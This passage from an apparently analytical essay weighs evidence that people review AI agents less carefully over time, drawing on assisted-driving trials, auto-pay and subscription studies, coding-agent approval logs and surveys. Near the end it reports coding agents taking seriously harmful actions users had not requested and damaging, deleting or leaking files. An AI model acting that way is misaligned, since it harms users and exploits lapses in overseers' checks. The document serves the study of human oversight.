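Errors were common in all of these experiments. The coding agent was wrong in four of six tasks, seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and half of the proposals or answers in the two display experiments were wrong. Participants still reviewed poorly, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approval prompts. But none of the studies compared a more reliable agent with a less reliable one, so they don't show that people check poorly because errors are rare, or that they check less as an agent improves.

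Judging by research on visual search, people would probably catch an even smaller share of errors if errors were rarer. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. But even if people approved every overreach by a delegate that overreached in only 1% of its actions, approved overreach would make up 1% of all actions, compared with almost 16% in Yan's first group.

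The value of a better prompt also depends on how often proposals are unsafe. Compared with the short description, the consequence display took about 17 seconds longer per decision and reduced approvals of unsafe proposals by 31 percentage points. Half of all proposals in the experiment were unsafe, so the display prevented one unsafe approval in every six or seven decisions, for less than two minutes of extra reading. If 1% of proposals were unsafe and people detected them equally well, preventing one unsafe approval would take about 324 decisions and an hour and a half of extra reading. At $30 an hour, that is worth doing only if the average unsafe action costs more than about $45. The display could therefore be worth the extra time for flights but not for groceries.

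### The missing experiment

None of these studies followed the same people for weeks while randomly varying their delegate's error rate. Only that kind of trial could show directly whether a more reliable delegate causes its user to check less over time, and whether more errors get through as a result.

Observing ordinary users can't fully replace an experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent-written code tended to approve more of it and scrutinize it less over time. But nobody had assigned the error rates at random, so better code could explain part of the change.

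The delegates' error rates would determine which form of the reliability paradox the trial could test. If one group's delegate errs 10% of the time and users catch 60% of the errors, as in the earlier example, errors go uncaught 4% of the time. A second group whose delegate errs 2% of the time could catch a smaller share of errors, but its uncaught errors could not exceed 2%. A third group with a 6% error rate could have more uncaught errors than the first, if its users caught less than a third of the delegate's errors.

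Participants would need to use the delegate for their own chores and be free to turn on auto-approve or ignore the log. Each week, the experimenters would record how many actions each participant reviewed and how many known errors they caught. If the groups differed from the first day and then stayed level, the delegate's accuracy would affect review without causing decay. If the groups started out alike and diverged over time, the error rate would be causing decay.

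#### Planting mistakes

Silent errors are hard to count because often only the user can recognize them. The experimenters could avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly inserting mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether people catch them, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. One of its examples is a doctor who uses AI-drafted replies to patients. For a delegate, each planted mistake could violate a preference the user stated when she joined, such as no meetings before nine.

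Hunter and colleagues advise investigators to make sure they can stop a drill before it does serious harm, to repair any damage and to explain the drill to users afterwards. The experimenters could hold back a wrong message after the user approves it. But if they quietly repaired every planted mistake, she would never experience the results of poor reviewing, and the delegate would seem better than it was. So they would have to let some inexpensive mistakes through, such as buying the wrong yogurt, and refund her.

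Planting mistakes can also change the checking behavior that the trial is meant to measure. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that fake threats in airport scanners make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. The experimenters would therefore have to count planted mistakes toward each group's assigned error rate and avoid telling users about a mistake as soon as they missed it. Users would also have to agree to the deception in advance, which might make them suspicious. Giving everyone the same explanation would keep the comparison between groups fair, but all the groups might check more than ordinary users do.

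#### How many people it would take

A delegate that does 50 chores a week and errs on 2% of them would make about four errors a month. The trial would need roughly 350 errors in each group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 30%. If the comparison uses only the final month, that requires about 90 people in the 2% group. The real number would be higher, because a person who misses one error is more likely to miss another. A three-month trial with several hundred people would be expensive for a university but small for a company with millions of users.

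The same trial could measure how long people stay alert after a visible failure. *Micro-randomized trials*, which *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes for health apps, randomize the same person repeatedly at set decision points. The experimenters could make a booking fail visibly at a random moment, then plant a silent error one, five or twenty actions later. This method works less well for testing the effect of the overall error rate, because users carry their impression of the delegate from one week to the next. Each person's delegate should therefore keep the same error rate for months.

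A developer could run a rougher version without planting anything. It could give a new, more accurate model to a randomly chosen half of its users and keep the other half on the old one for a few months. It would then compare how the two groups review their delegates' actions, and ask some users in each group to go back over a random sample of those actions and mark the ones they would have refused.

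## Long-run evidence from assisted driving and automatic payments

Until someone runs that trial, the longest records of people using automation that is usually right come from cars and household bills. Many cars now have *partial automation*, which steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when it fails. Many households let companies take money from their accounts each month without anyone looking at a bill. These drivers and households use the automation for their own purposes and decide how closely to check it, unlike the participants in the cockpit simulations.

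### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving it. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that ten volunteers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when they drove unaided.

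The size of the change is easy to misquote. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally said that drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. After finding errors in the video coding, IIHS raised this to 17 times and described it as the increase since the beginning of the month. But *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives 17 as the comparison between Pilot Assist and unaided driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the odds rose about 9.5 times. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first half of the month and 6.2% in the second.

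The 2024 paper added 19 drivers and divided all 29 into three groups, because Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Unaided, weeks 1–2 | Unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
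|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first and less careful later, a pattern consistent with review decay. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and hardly changed. Its members drove much more on highways, and the researcher who introduced them to the car had emphasized the automation's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may bring on distraction sooner. If so, some people would review a delegate poorly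 from the first week, especially if they had used it mainly for chores it does well.

The evidence for decay is weaker than the percentages make it look. Group A's late figure comes from one hour of driving, and group B's from about 36 minutes. Group A's overall rise in distraction was not statistically significant. The mix of drivers may also have changed, because some people tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up. If cautious drivers leave, the average driver who remains is more distracted even if nobody's habits have changed. Reagan and colleagues think these departures probably widened the difference between driving with and without Pilot Assist. A company that tracked how often its delegate's users opened the activity log could also mistake the loss of cautious users for a change in habits.

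A distracted driver does not necessarily miss anything, either. Eating while the car steers is presumably safer than eating while steering. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers are safer overall with partial automation than without it. IIHS noted in 2020 that field tests suggested safety benefits from adaptive cruise control, but that neither those tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding automatic steering. Inattention may cancel out the safety benefits of automatic steering, or the steering may prevent few crashes to begin with. The Volvo trial therefore supports the claim that people check less, but does not show that they miss more errors.

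### Learning to silence the reminder

Partially automated cars remind drivers to pay attention, much as an AI delegate asks for approval. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how 14 people new to such systems responded to these reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car's system, Autopilot, showed an icon and a flashing light if it didn't sense the driver turning the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and finally refused to steer for the rest of the trip.

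Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated to a later stage fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and glances away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

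These drivers became better at responding to the reminder but paid less attention, so a count of escalated reminders alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. IIHS president David Harkey made a similar point in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), saying that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention. Similarly, a user who learns that tapping "approve" dismisses a delegate's prompt may get faster at tapping.

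The reminders did some good. Only one of the 16 lockouts came in the last week, and the driver responsible for 12 of them also became quicker to respond. The sensor was crude, and many first-stage reminders were false alarms, since drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of about half of them. Mueller and colleagues examined behavior only around the reminders, so their study can't show how attention changed over whole trips.

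Later cars can monitor the driver's face with cameras, but this has not solved the problem either. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of the 14 systems met all of the requirements for monitoring drivers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some had cars that keep steering when the driver makes a small correction, while others had cars that switch the automated steering off. The survey is weak evidence that shared steering keeps drivers engaged, because owners chose their cars and reported their own behavior. An AI delegate could similarly let the user change one item in a basket without having to take over the whole order.

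### Why MIT found alert drivers

An earlier MIT study of Tesla drivers seems to contradict this. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, 8,729 of which involved a "tricky situation." Several people watched each of these 8,729 and agreed that the driver had responded in time in every case. The researchers concluded that drivers remained "functionally vigilant."

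Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of tricky situations and reacted quickly to it in another 4.5%. The rest fell into a category called "other," and none involved a slow response.

The drivers were not typical. In a critical article for The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer explains that the long-term participants owned their Teslas and that MIT found them through flyers, social networks and online forums, including one popular with enthusiasts and investors. Such drivers may know the system's weaknesses unusually well, and may want it to look safe. Other participants drove MIT's own cars after having their driving records checked and receiving more training than most buyers get. Niedermeyer says his dealings with Fridman affected his view of the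 work, but the objection about recruitment doesn't depend on trusting him.

Self-selection probably explains only part of the difference. Like the Tesla drivers, the Volvo drivers volunteered, received training and were filmed. The main distinction is that the Volvo drivers borrowed a car they had not chosen, while many of the Tesla drivers had bought theirs.

The choice of measure matters more, because Fridman and colleagues started from occasions when Autopilot was switched off. If a driver failed to notice that the car was drifting and it corrected itself, the incident would not appear in the data. By the rule of three described earlier, no late responses in 8,729 cases would put the rate of late responses below about one in 2,900, but only among problems that ended in a takeover. For a delegate, the equivalent would be to study only the orders that users corrected and report that users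 had noticed the problem in all of them.

The result is still some evidence that drivers were not often badly inattentive. If they had been, some of the takeovers should have been late and frantic, and the researchers found none like that. The data contained no crashes, but drivers covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, too few to rule out a rare disaster.

The Volvo study recorded what drivers did with their eyes and hands, whether or not there was anything to notice. A driver who ate on a straight, empty road but looked up before a difficult junction would count as distracted in the Volvo study and vigilant in the Tesla study. Neither study measured the catch rate, which would require a list of every error the car made, including those the driver never noticed.

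Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT later used a measure closer to the Volvo one and got a less reassuring result. They studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after taking over from Autopilot. The technology site Input reports that they analyzed 290 takeovers started by the driver and found longer glances away from the road with Autopilot on. According to a passage quoted by the car news site Electrek, drivers looked at the road less before a takeover than after it. But people probably take over when driving gets harder, and they would look at the road more then in any car.

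#### Errors every few miles

In the 2019 study, tricky situations came up about once every 13 Autopilot miles on average. According to Rei's summary, the study suggested that drivers stayed alert partly because they met the system's limits too often to trust it too much. If so, drivers might become less alert as the systems improve, which is the reliability paradox. The study did not test this, because it did not compare drivers whose cars made more errors with drivers whose cars made fewer.

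More recent systems still fail often in heavy traffic. AAA (2025), the American motoring association, tested several and counted events such as a poor response to a car cutting in. These happened every 2.3 miles with systems that require hands on the wheel and every 7.2 miles with hands-off systems. AAA's drivers intervened in 85% of these events.

Someone using an AI delegate that is nearly always right might encounter only one error a week, and might not recognize it. If the Tesla drivers stayed alert because they often saw problems, their alertness is weak evidence that this user will stay alert too.

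### Electricity bills that nobody has to open

Utilities and other companies began to offer automatic bill payment around 2005, according to Duke Today (2015). Before enrolling, a customer has to look at a bill to pay it. Enrolling doesn't change the bill or the price, and she can still read the statement, but she no longer has to. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) used this change to test whether people use more when they stop looking at the price.

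Sexton studied electricity because customers choose how much of it to use. The billing records came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, and ran from 1994 to 2010, covering many years before automatic payment and several years after. If customers who enroll begin to use more electricity than similar customers who still pay by hand, and both face the same prices, the likely reason is that the first group no longer notices the cost. ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill* reports that residential customers on automatic payment used up to 6% more electricity, and commercial customers 8% more.

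The main weakness of Sexton's study is that customers chose when to enroll. A couple who have a baby might sign up to save time and also start running the washing machine every day. Records from before enrollment help rule out the possibility that heavy users were more likely to sign up, but they don't help rule out a change in the household at the time of enrollment. Sexton also inferred from customers' electricity use that they had stopped reading their bills, without observing this directly.

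The utility charged the correct amount for the electricity people used, so the study doesn't measure missed errors. It does suggest that a delegate could lead its user to spend more by buying things without making her look at the total. Counting errors would miss this extra spending, because she might have approved each purchase separately.

### What happens when a card is replaced

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, came much closer to counting payments that people no longer wanted. Someone who has lost interest in a streaming service but hasn't noticed the monthly charge looks like a satisfied customer. To tell the two apart, the economists studied what happened when banks replaced customers' credit or debit cards. A customer usually has to give the service her new card details or the subscription ends, so she has to decide whether she still wants it. In other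 months, the subscription renews automatically.

The data came from a large American payment card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. The final sample had 635,021 pairs of a card account and a service, drawn from ten large subscription services and customers whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. A card's expiry date has nothing to do with how much its owner likes a service, so the three groups should have valued their subscriptions about equally. If the customers whose card was replaced in month 12 leave in large numbers that month while the others do not, the replacement must be the cause.

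This happened at all ten services. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers who were still subscribed fell by about 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months. The drop is spread over two months because the data did not show exactly when the new card arrived. Beyond the usual losses, roughly 12 of every 100 original subscribers stopped paying once they had to act to continue.

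Subscribers might just have moved the subscription to another card while waiting for the new one. Einav and colleagues checked this against the account's other spending. The number of grocery purchases returned completely to its earlier level, and gas purchases fell by only 0.18%, so people had not abandoned the card.

#### How often subscribers pay attention

Einav and colleagues built a simple model to estimate attention from the drop. The value each customer places on the service drifts from month to month. In an ordinary month she is attentive with probability λ, and if attentive, she cancels when the service is worth less to her than its price. In the month her card is replaced, she is always attentive. When λ is low, unwanted subscriptions pile up and then end together when the card is replaced. There would be no sudden drop if λ were 1.

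The average estimate of λ was 0.18, so a typical subscriber made an active decision about once every five or six months. Estimates ranged from 0.50 for one service (a decision every two months) to below 0.05 for another (about every 22 months). Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what fully attentive customers would have generated. For the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, while fully attentive customers would have kept it for 3.9 months.

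λ resembles the review rate, *r*, but does not by itself show review decay. The model assumes that attention stays the same over time, and the drop was about as large for cards replaced after 6 months as after 18. Subscribers may simply have paid little attention from early on, like the drivers in group C. By month 18 fewer subscribers remained, though, so a drop of the same size was a larger share of them. That leaves room for some decline in attention, or for unwanted subscriptions to have built up.

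#### Inattention or effort

Some customers may know they are paying for something they don't want but keep putting off canceling because it is a nuisance. Einav and colleagues built a second model in which everyone is attentive but acting takes effort. It fitted about half of the services as well as the first model did and the others a little worse, and implied an even larger average increase in revenue, 120%. The data can't show which explanation is right, but the economists favor inattention, partly because nearly 90% of people in a survey had underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

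If effort is the cause, some of the subscribers who left may have liked the service slightly, but not enough to type in a card number. About a fifth of accounts that dropped a service for at least two months returned to it within the period studied. Strulov-Shlain's *Discussion* of the paper accepts that many subscribers would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended, but says it is unclear how bad this is. For delegates, the effort explanation is close to the cost threshold, under which a user knows about small errors and sensibly lets them go.

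People also seem to foresee some of their own inertia. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment with a European newspaper in which Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain offered some people a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended by itself. Fewer people signed up for the one that renewed. Some users of a delegate may likewise refuse to give it standing permission because they expect to forget about it.

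#### Forcing a decision

Forcing people to pay attention could also help. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue sellers earn from inattention, assuming the same people signed up at the same prices. A delegate could let each standing permission expire after a while unless its user renewed it.

If the developer chose the expiry dates at random, it could measure neglect in the same way as the card study. Suppose 3% of users change or cancel their weekly grocery order in an ordinary month, but 15% do so in a month when the permission expires. Then about 12% of users had been letting through an order they would not have chosen again, provided that users who did nothing when the permission expired wanted the order to stop. The developer could check this by asking them. The developer would not need to plant mistakes,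 but the method works only for continuing arrangements, so it would not reveal a dinner invitation that the delegate had wrongly accepted.

### Which delegate tasks resemble driving and which resemble bills

A driver who misses an error can be hurt within seconds, but the evidence is in plain view through the windshield, so the difficulty is noticing it in time. A bill payer is in no danger but has to choose to look at the statement. Because it stays available for months, and reading it tomorrow is nearly as good as reading it today, it is easy never to read it.

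Driving is therefore the closer comparison for tasks in which the user can still step in while the delegate works, such as when it fills a basket in a visible browser window or asks her to confirm a flight. The Tesla reminders are probably the best guide to approval prompts, because both require a busy person to show, with a small hand movement, that she is paying attention. But a driver has to stay in the car, whereas a user can close the app, and fear of a crash probably keeps many drivers more attentive than anyone would be about a grocery order.

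Automatic payments are closer than assisted driving to a delegate's repeat orders, paid subscriptions and standing permissions, and to the activity logs that users can open at any time. They also show how an error can arise without any fault in the automation. The subscription service charges the same amount for the same thing every month, and the charge becomes wrong because the customer's needs have changed. Similarly, a delegate that learned in January that its user likes a certain coffee could order it correctly for months, then keep ordering it every week after she gave up caffeine.

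When an AI delegate changes a meeting, the user can check her calendar whenever she likes, much as she could check a bill. As the meeting approaches, the situation becomes more like driving because she has less time to catch a mistake. A message to a friend fits neither comparison well, since the user gets no monthly charge to remind her that it was wrong.

Neither setting shows how greater reliability affects checking, because nobody randomly assigned people to better or worse automation. The Volvo updates came closest to such a test. After the first update, the steering cut out less often, and group B was somewhat more distracted with Pilot Assist than group A in both halves of the month. But the groups were different people driving at different times of year, and the comparison for the second half of the month rests on little more than an hour and a half of driving. In AAA's test, hands-off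 systems had fewer problems than hands-on ones, but they also monitor drivers differently, so comparing their users would not isolate the effect of reliability either. The reliability of automatic payments hardly varied, since the companies nearly always took the correct amount.

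## What users of deployed agents do and report

An AI agent chooses its own steps, unlike cruise control or automatic payments, which each do one fixed job. Programmers have had the most practice supervising such agents, because coding agents can change files and run commands on their computers. The companies that provide these agents can count how often users approve an action, refuse it or interrupt the work.

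*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

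Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, checking has declined less than the fall in approvals suggests, because some of it now happens while the agent works instead of before it acts.

### What the interruptions show

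Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, but once they switch to auto-approve, they can stop it only by interrupting.

A rough calculation suggests that greater use of auto-approve doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. If people interrupted at one fixed rate with auto-approve and another without it, those rates would have to be about 21% and 1% to produce the rise. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode. Anthropic notes that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

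Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction and didn't get one, so the share of errors that users catch could have risen or fallen.

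The most experienced people in the comparison were also unusually heavy users. It covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day, including weekends. They may have been readier to trust the agent from the beginning, while people who disliked it presumably left. To show that users change with experience, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

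### Whether better models led to less checking

In the same report, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If users had relaxed because each new model was more reliable, turn length should have jumped at some of those releases. Users' growing familiarity with the agent fits the smooth rise better, although more ambitious tasks and product improvements could also explain it.

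The second figure comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better agent needs less correcting even from a user who watches it just as closely, so this fall does not by itself show the reliability paradox. If the success rate had risen from 30% to 60%, for example, failures would have fallen by 43%, slightly more than the 39% fall in interventions.

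Programming also makes this kind of supervision unusually easy because software can be tested before release. Anthropic expects any move from approval to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Software engineering made up nearly half of Claude's actions through Anthropic's service for outside developers. Only 0.8% of all actions through the service appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer. A personal delegate that answers messages would take such actions every day.

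### Approving 97% of requests

Newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requested actions were bad. If 3% were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97%. If 20% were bad, users who refused 3% could have caught at most 15% of them.

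Anthropic contrasts this with plans. When Claude described how it intended to do a whole task and asked for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans. Part of the difference must come from what users were asked to approve. A single command is usually routine, while a plan involves many choices the user might have made differently, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't begun. But users clearly push back when a request concerns what they want done. A delegate might get more thoughtful answers by showing its plans for the week on one screen than by asking about the groceries, the meeting and the dinner separately.

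Many programmers had arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. After writing such a rule, perhaps with careful thought, a user reviews a smaller share of commands for months, even if their attention doesn't lapse any further.

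Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. About 17% of those who met it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often, which could explain part of the drop. The testers were also not working on their own projects. The decline happened within one sitting, so it resembles fatigue or a vigilance decrement more than a change over months. A delegate that sends three prompts a day might not tire its user in the same way.

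#### Replacing the user with an automatic check

To address poor reviewing, Anthropic offers "auto mode," in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic compared this with manual approval using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

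These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, the overall rate of harm would be the same in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

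Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. From then on, a fall in the number of actions people approve will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of settings. Anyone using later logs as evidence of growing trust will need to separate users who changed the setting from those who kept the default.

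There are no comparable figures for consumer delegates. Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have published approval or interruption rates for Muse or Dots. A report by OpenAI and three universities, described in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), measures use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the amount of text it produces. This indicates how much people delegate, but not how they review the result.

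### Drafts that people usually decline

People treat an assistant very differently when its work is often unsuitable. Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which staff can edit or ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The workers used only 19.4% of the drafts. According to NYU Stern, whose researchers took part in the study, a draft counted as used if a worker clicked "Start with Draft" instead of beginning the reply some other way.

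Use of the AI's drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the team refined the AI's instructions. This is consistent with people relying more on an assistant as it improves, although they wanted more than accuracy. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Drafts cut the median response time only from 355 seconds to 331, and the AI wrote them even for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

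Clinicians who click "Start with Draft" may still discard most of the text. In a Dutch-language trial, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from a draft for 58% of them. Of the replies started from a draft, only 43% kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, or about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that low use was typical of trials in real clinics and that staff needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

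A worker who opens a blank reply may not have read the AI's draft, so this choice doesn't show that people review poor drafts carefully. People who frequently edit drafts can still miss mistakes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study in which physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

People can miss more mistakes in total after an assistant becomes more accurate, because they use it more. Suppose a user sends 20 of every 100 replies an assistant drafts, and one in ten of those contains a mistake she doesn't notice, so she sends two faulty replies. The drafts then improve, so she sends 80, and only one in 25 contains a mistake she misses. She now sends 3.2 faulty replies, although she reads each draft as carefully as before. Whether she is worse off depends on how many mistakes she used to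 make in the replies she wrote herself, and on how much time she saves.

### What programmers say about their own approvals

Logs record clicks but not the reasons for them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about those reasons in interviews with 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then in a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

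| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful about them over time | 33.6% |
| Paying less attention after the agent had performed reliably | 31.8% |
| Sometimes skipping the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain wider powers more carefully | 76.6% |

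About a third of these people say they have become less careful in reviewing their agent's work, and about a third link how closely they oversee an agent to how reliable it has been. Salerno and colleagues think the first figure is probably an underestimate, since people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful. The survey's respondents do seem to have judged themselves generously. Nearly three quarters said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

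The interviews suggest that people approve an agent's requests for several reasons. One programmer had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing how alike the requests were. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Others had gained confidence in a particular agent or relied on the closed environment it ran in. One, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

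A better delegate would affect these causes differently. Trust should grow as errors become rarer, so a user who skips reviews because she trusts the delegate fits the reliability paradox. A user worn out by prompts would be just as tired if the delegate were more accurate but asked just as often. Fewer prompts might help her, but neither fewer prompts nor greater accuracy would help someone in a hurry. So checking would decline somewhat over time even with a mediocre delegate, if people kept using it.

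Salerno and colleagues also warn developers not to assume that repeated approval reflects a stable preference. This is especially important for personal delegates, which learn what their users want. If a user approves the same party food three times without reading the list, her delegate may conclude that she likes it. Failing to check the list would then let one error through and make the next more likely.

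Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point that skills fade with disuse to people who supervise AI agents. They cite programmers who felt distant from code they had to review and then struggled to fix even simple problems in it. A user who no longer arranges her own meetings will still know whether she likes her friends, but she may stop knowing which weeks are full, and a wrong time will look less odd to her. She would then be less likely to catch a mistake even if she read every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, much of it on different kinds of automation, and they don't measure how fast such knowledge fades.

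Of the surveyed programmers, 58.9% said they would never give agents access to email or other personal information, so most would not have used a delegate like Muse as its makers intend. Coding agents seldom need to read email, and some of the programmers might answer differently about a product built to do so. Still, people who connect their inbox to a delegate are presumably more trusting than average, so a survey of programmers could easily overstate how carefully those users check.

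### Accuracy at work and in private life

People may also check less at home because they care less about mistakes there. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked 170 people in English-speaking countries how important it was that AI tools be accurate in each setting. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24.1% at work and 8.8% in private life. Including those who answered "very important", the shares were 67.0% and 32.9%.

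By the cost formula, a person who minds errors less at home than at work would sensibly stop reviewing a private delegate earlier than an office one. Programmers' behavior may therefore be a poor guide to what delegate users do, because programmers are mostly at work, have tests to run and may have to answer to an employer for errors.

However, the survey measured what people want from a tool, not how often they check it. Besanson and Todeschini ran it in September 2024, two years before Muse and Dots, and left "accurate" undefined. Someone thinking of film recommendations could reasonably answer that accuracy hardly matters in private life, and still read a flight booking twice. Respondents were also more likely to expect a significant impact from losing AI apps in private life (34.1%) than at work (15.3%), so having lower standards there did not mean they cared little about the tools.

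### Reports of damaged files

Surveys and logs seldom show what happened when a user failed to stop a harmful action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The title refers to "YOLO mode," a nickname for auto-approve.

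User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 (including six of those 80), the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a prompt might ask to run a file called setup.py without showing what the file contained, so even a user who read the prompt carefully before approving it would have missed the problem.

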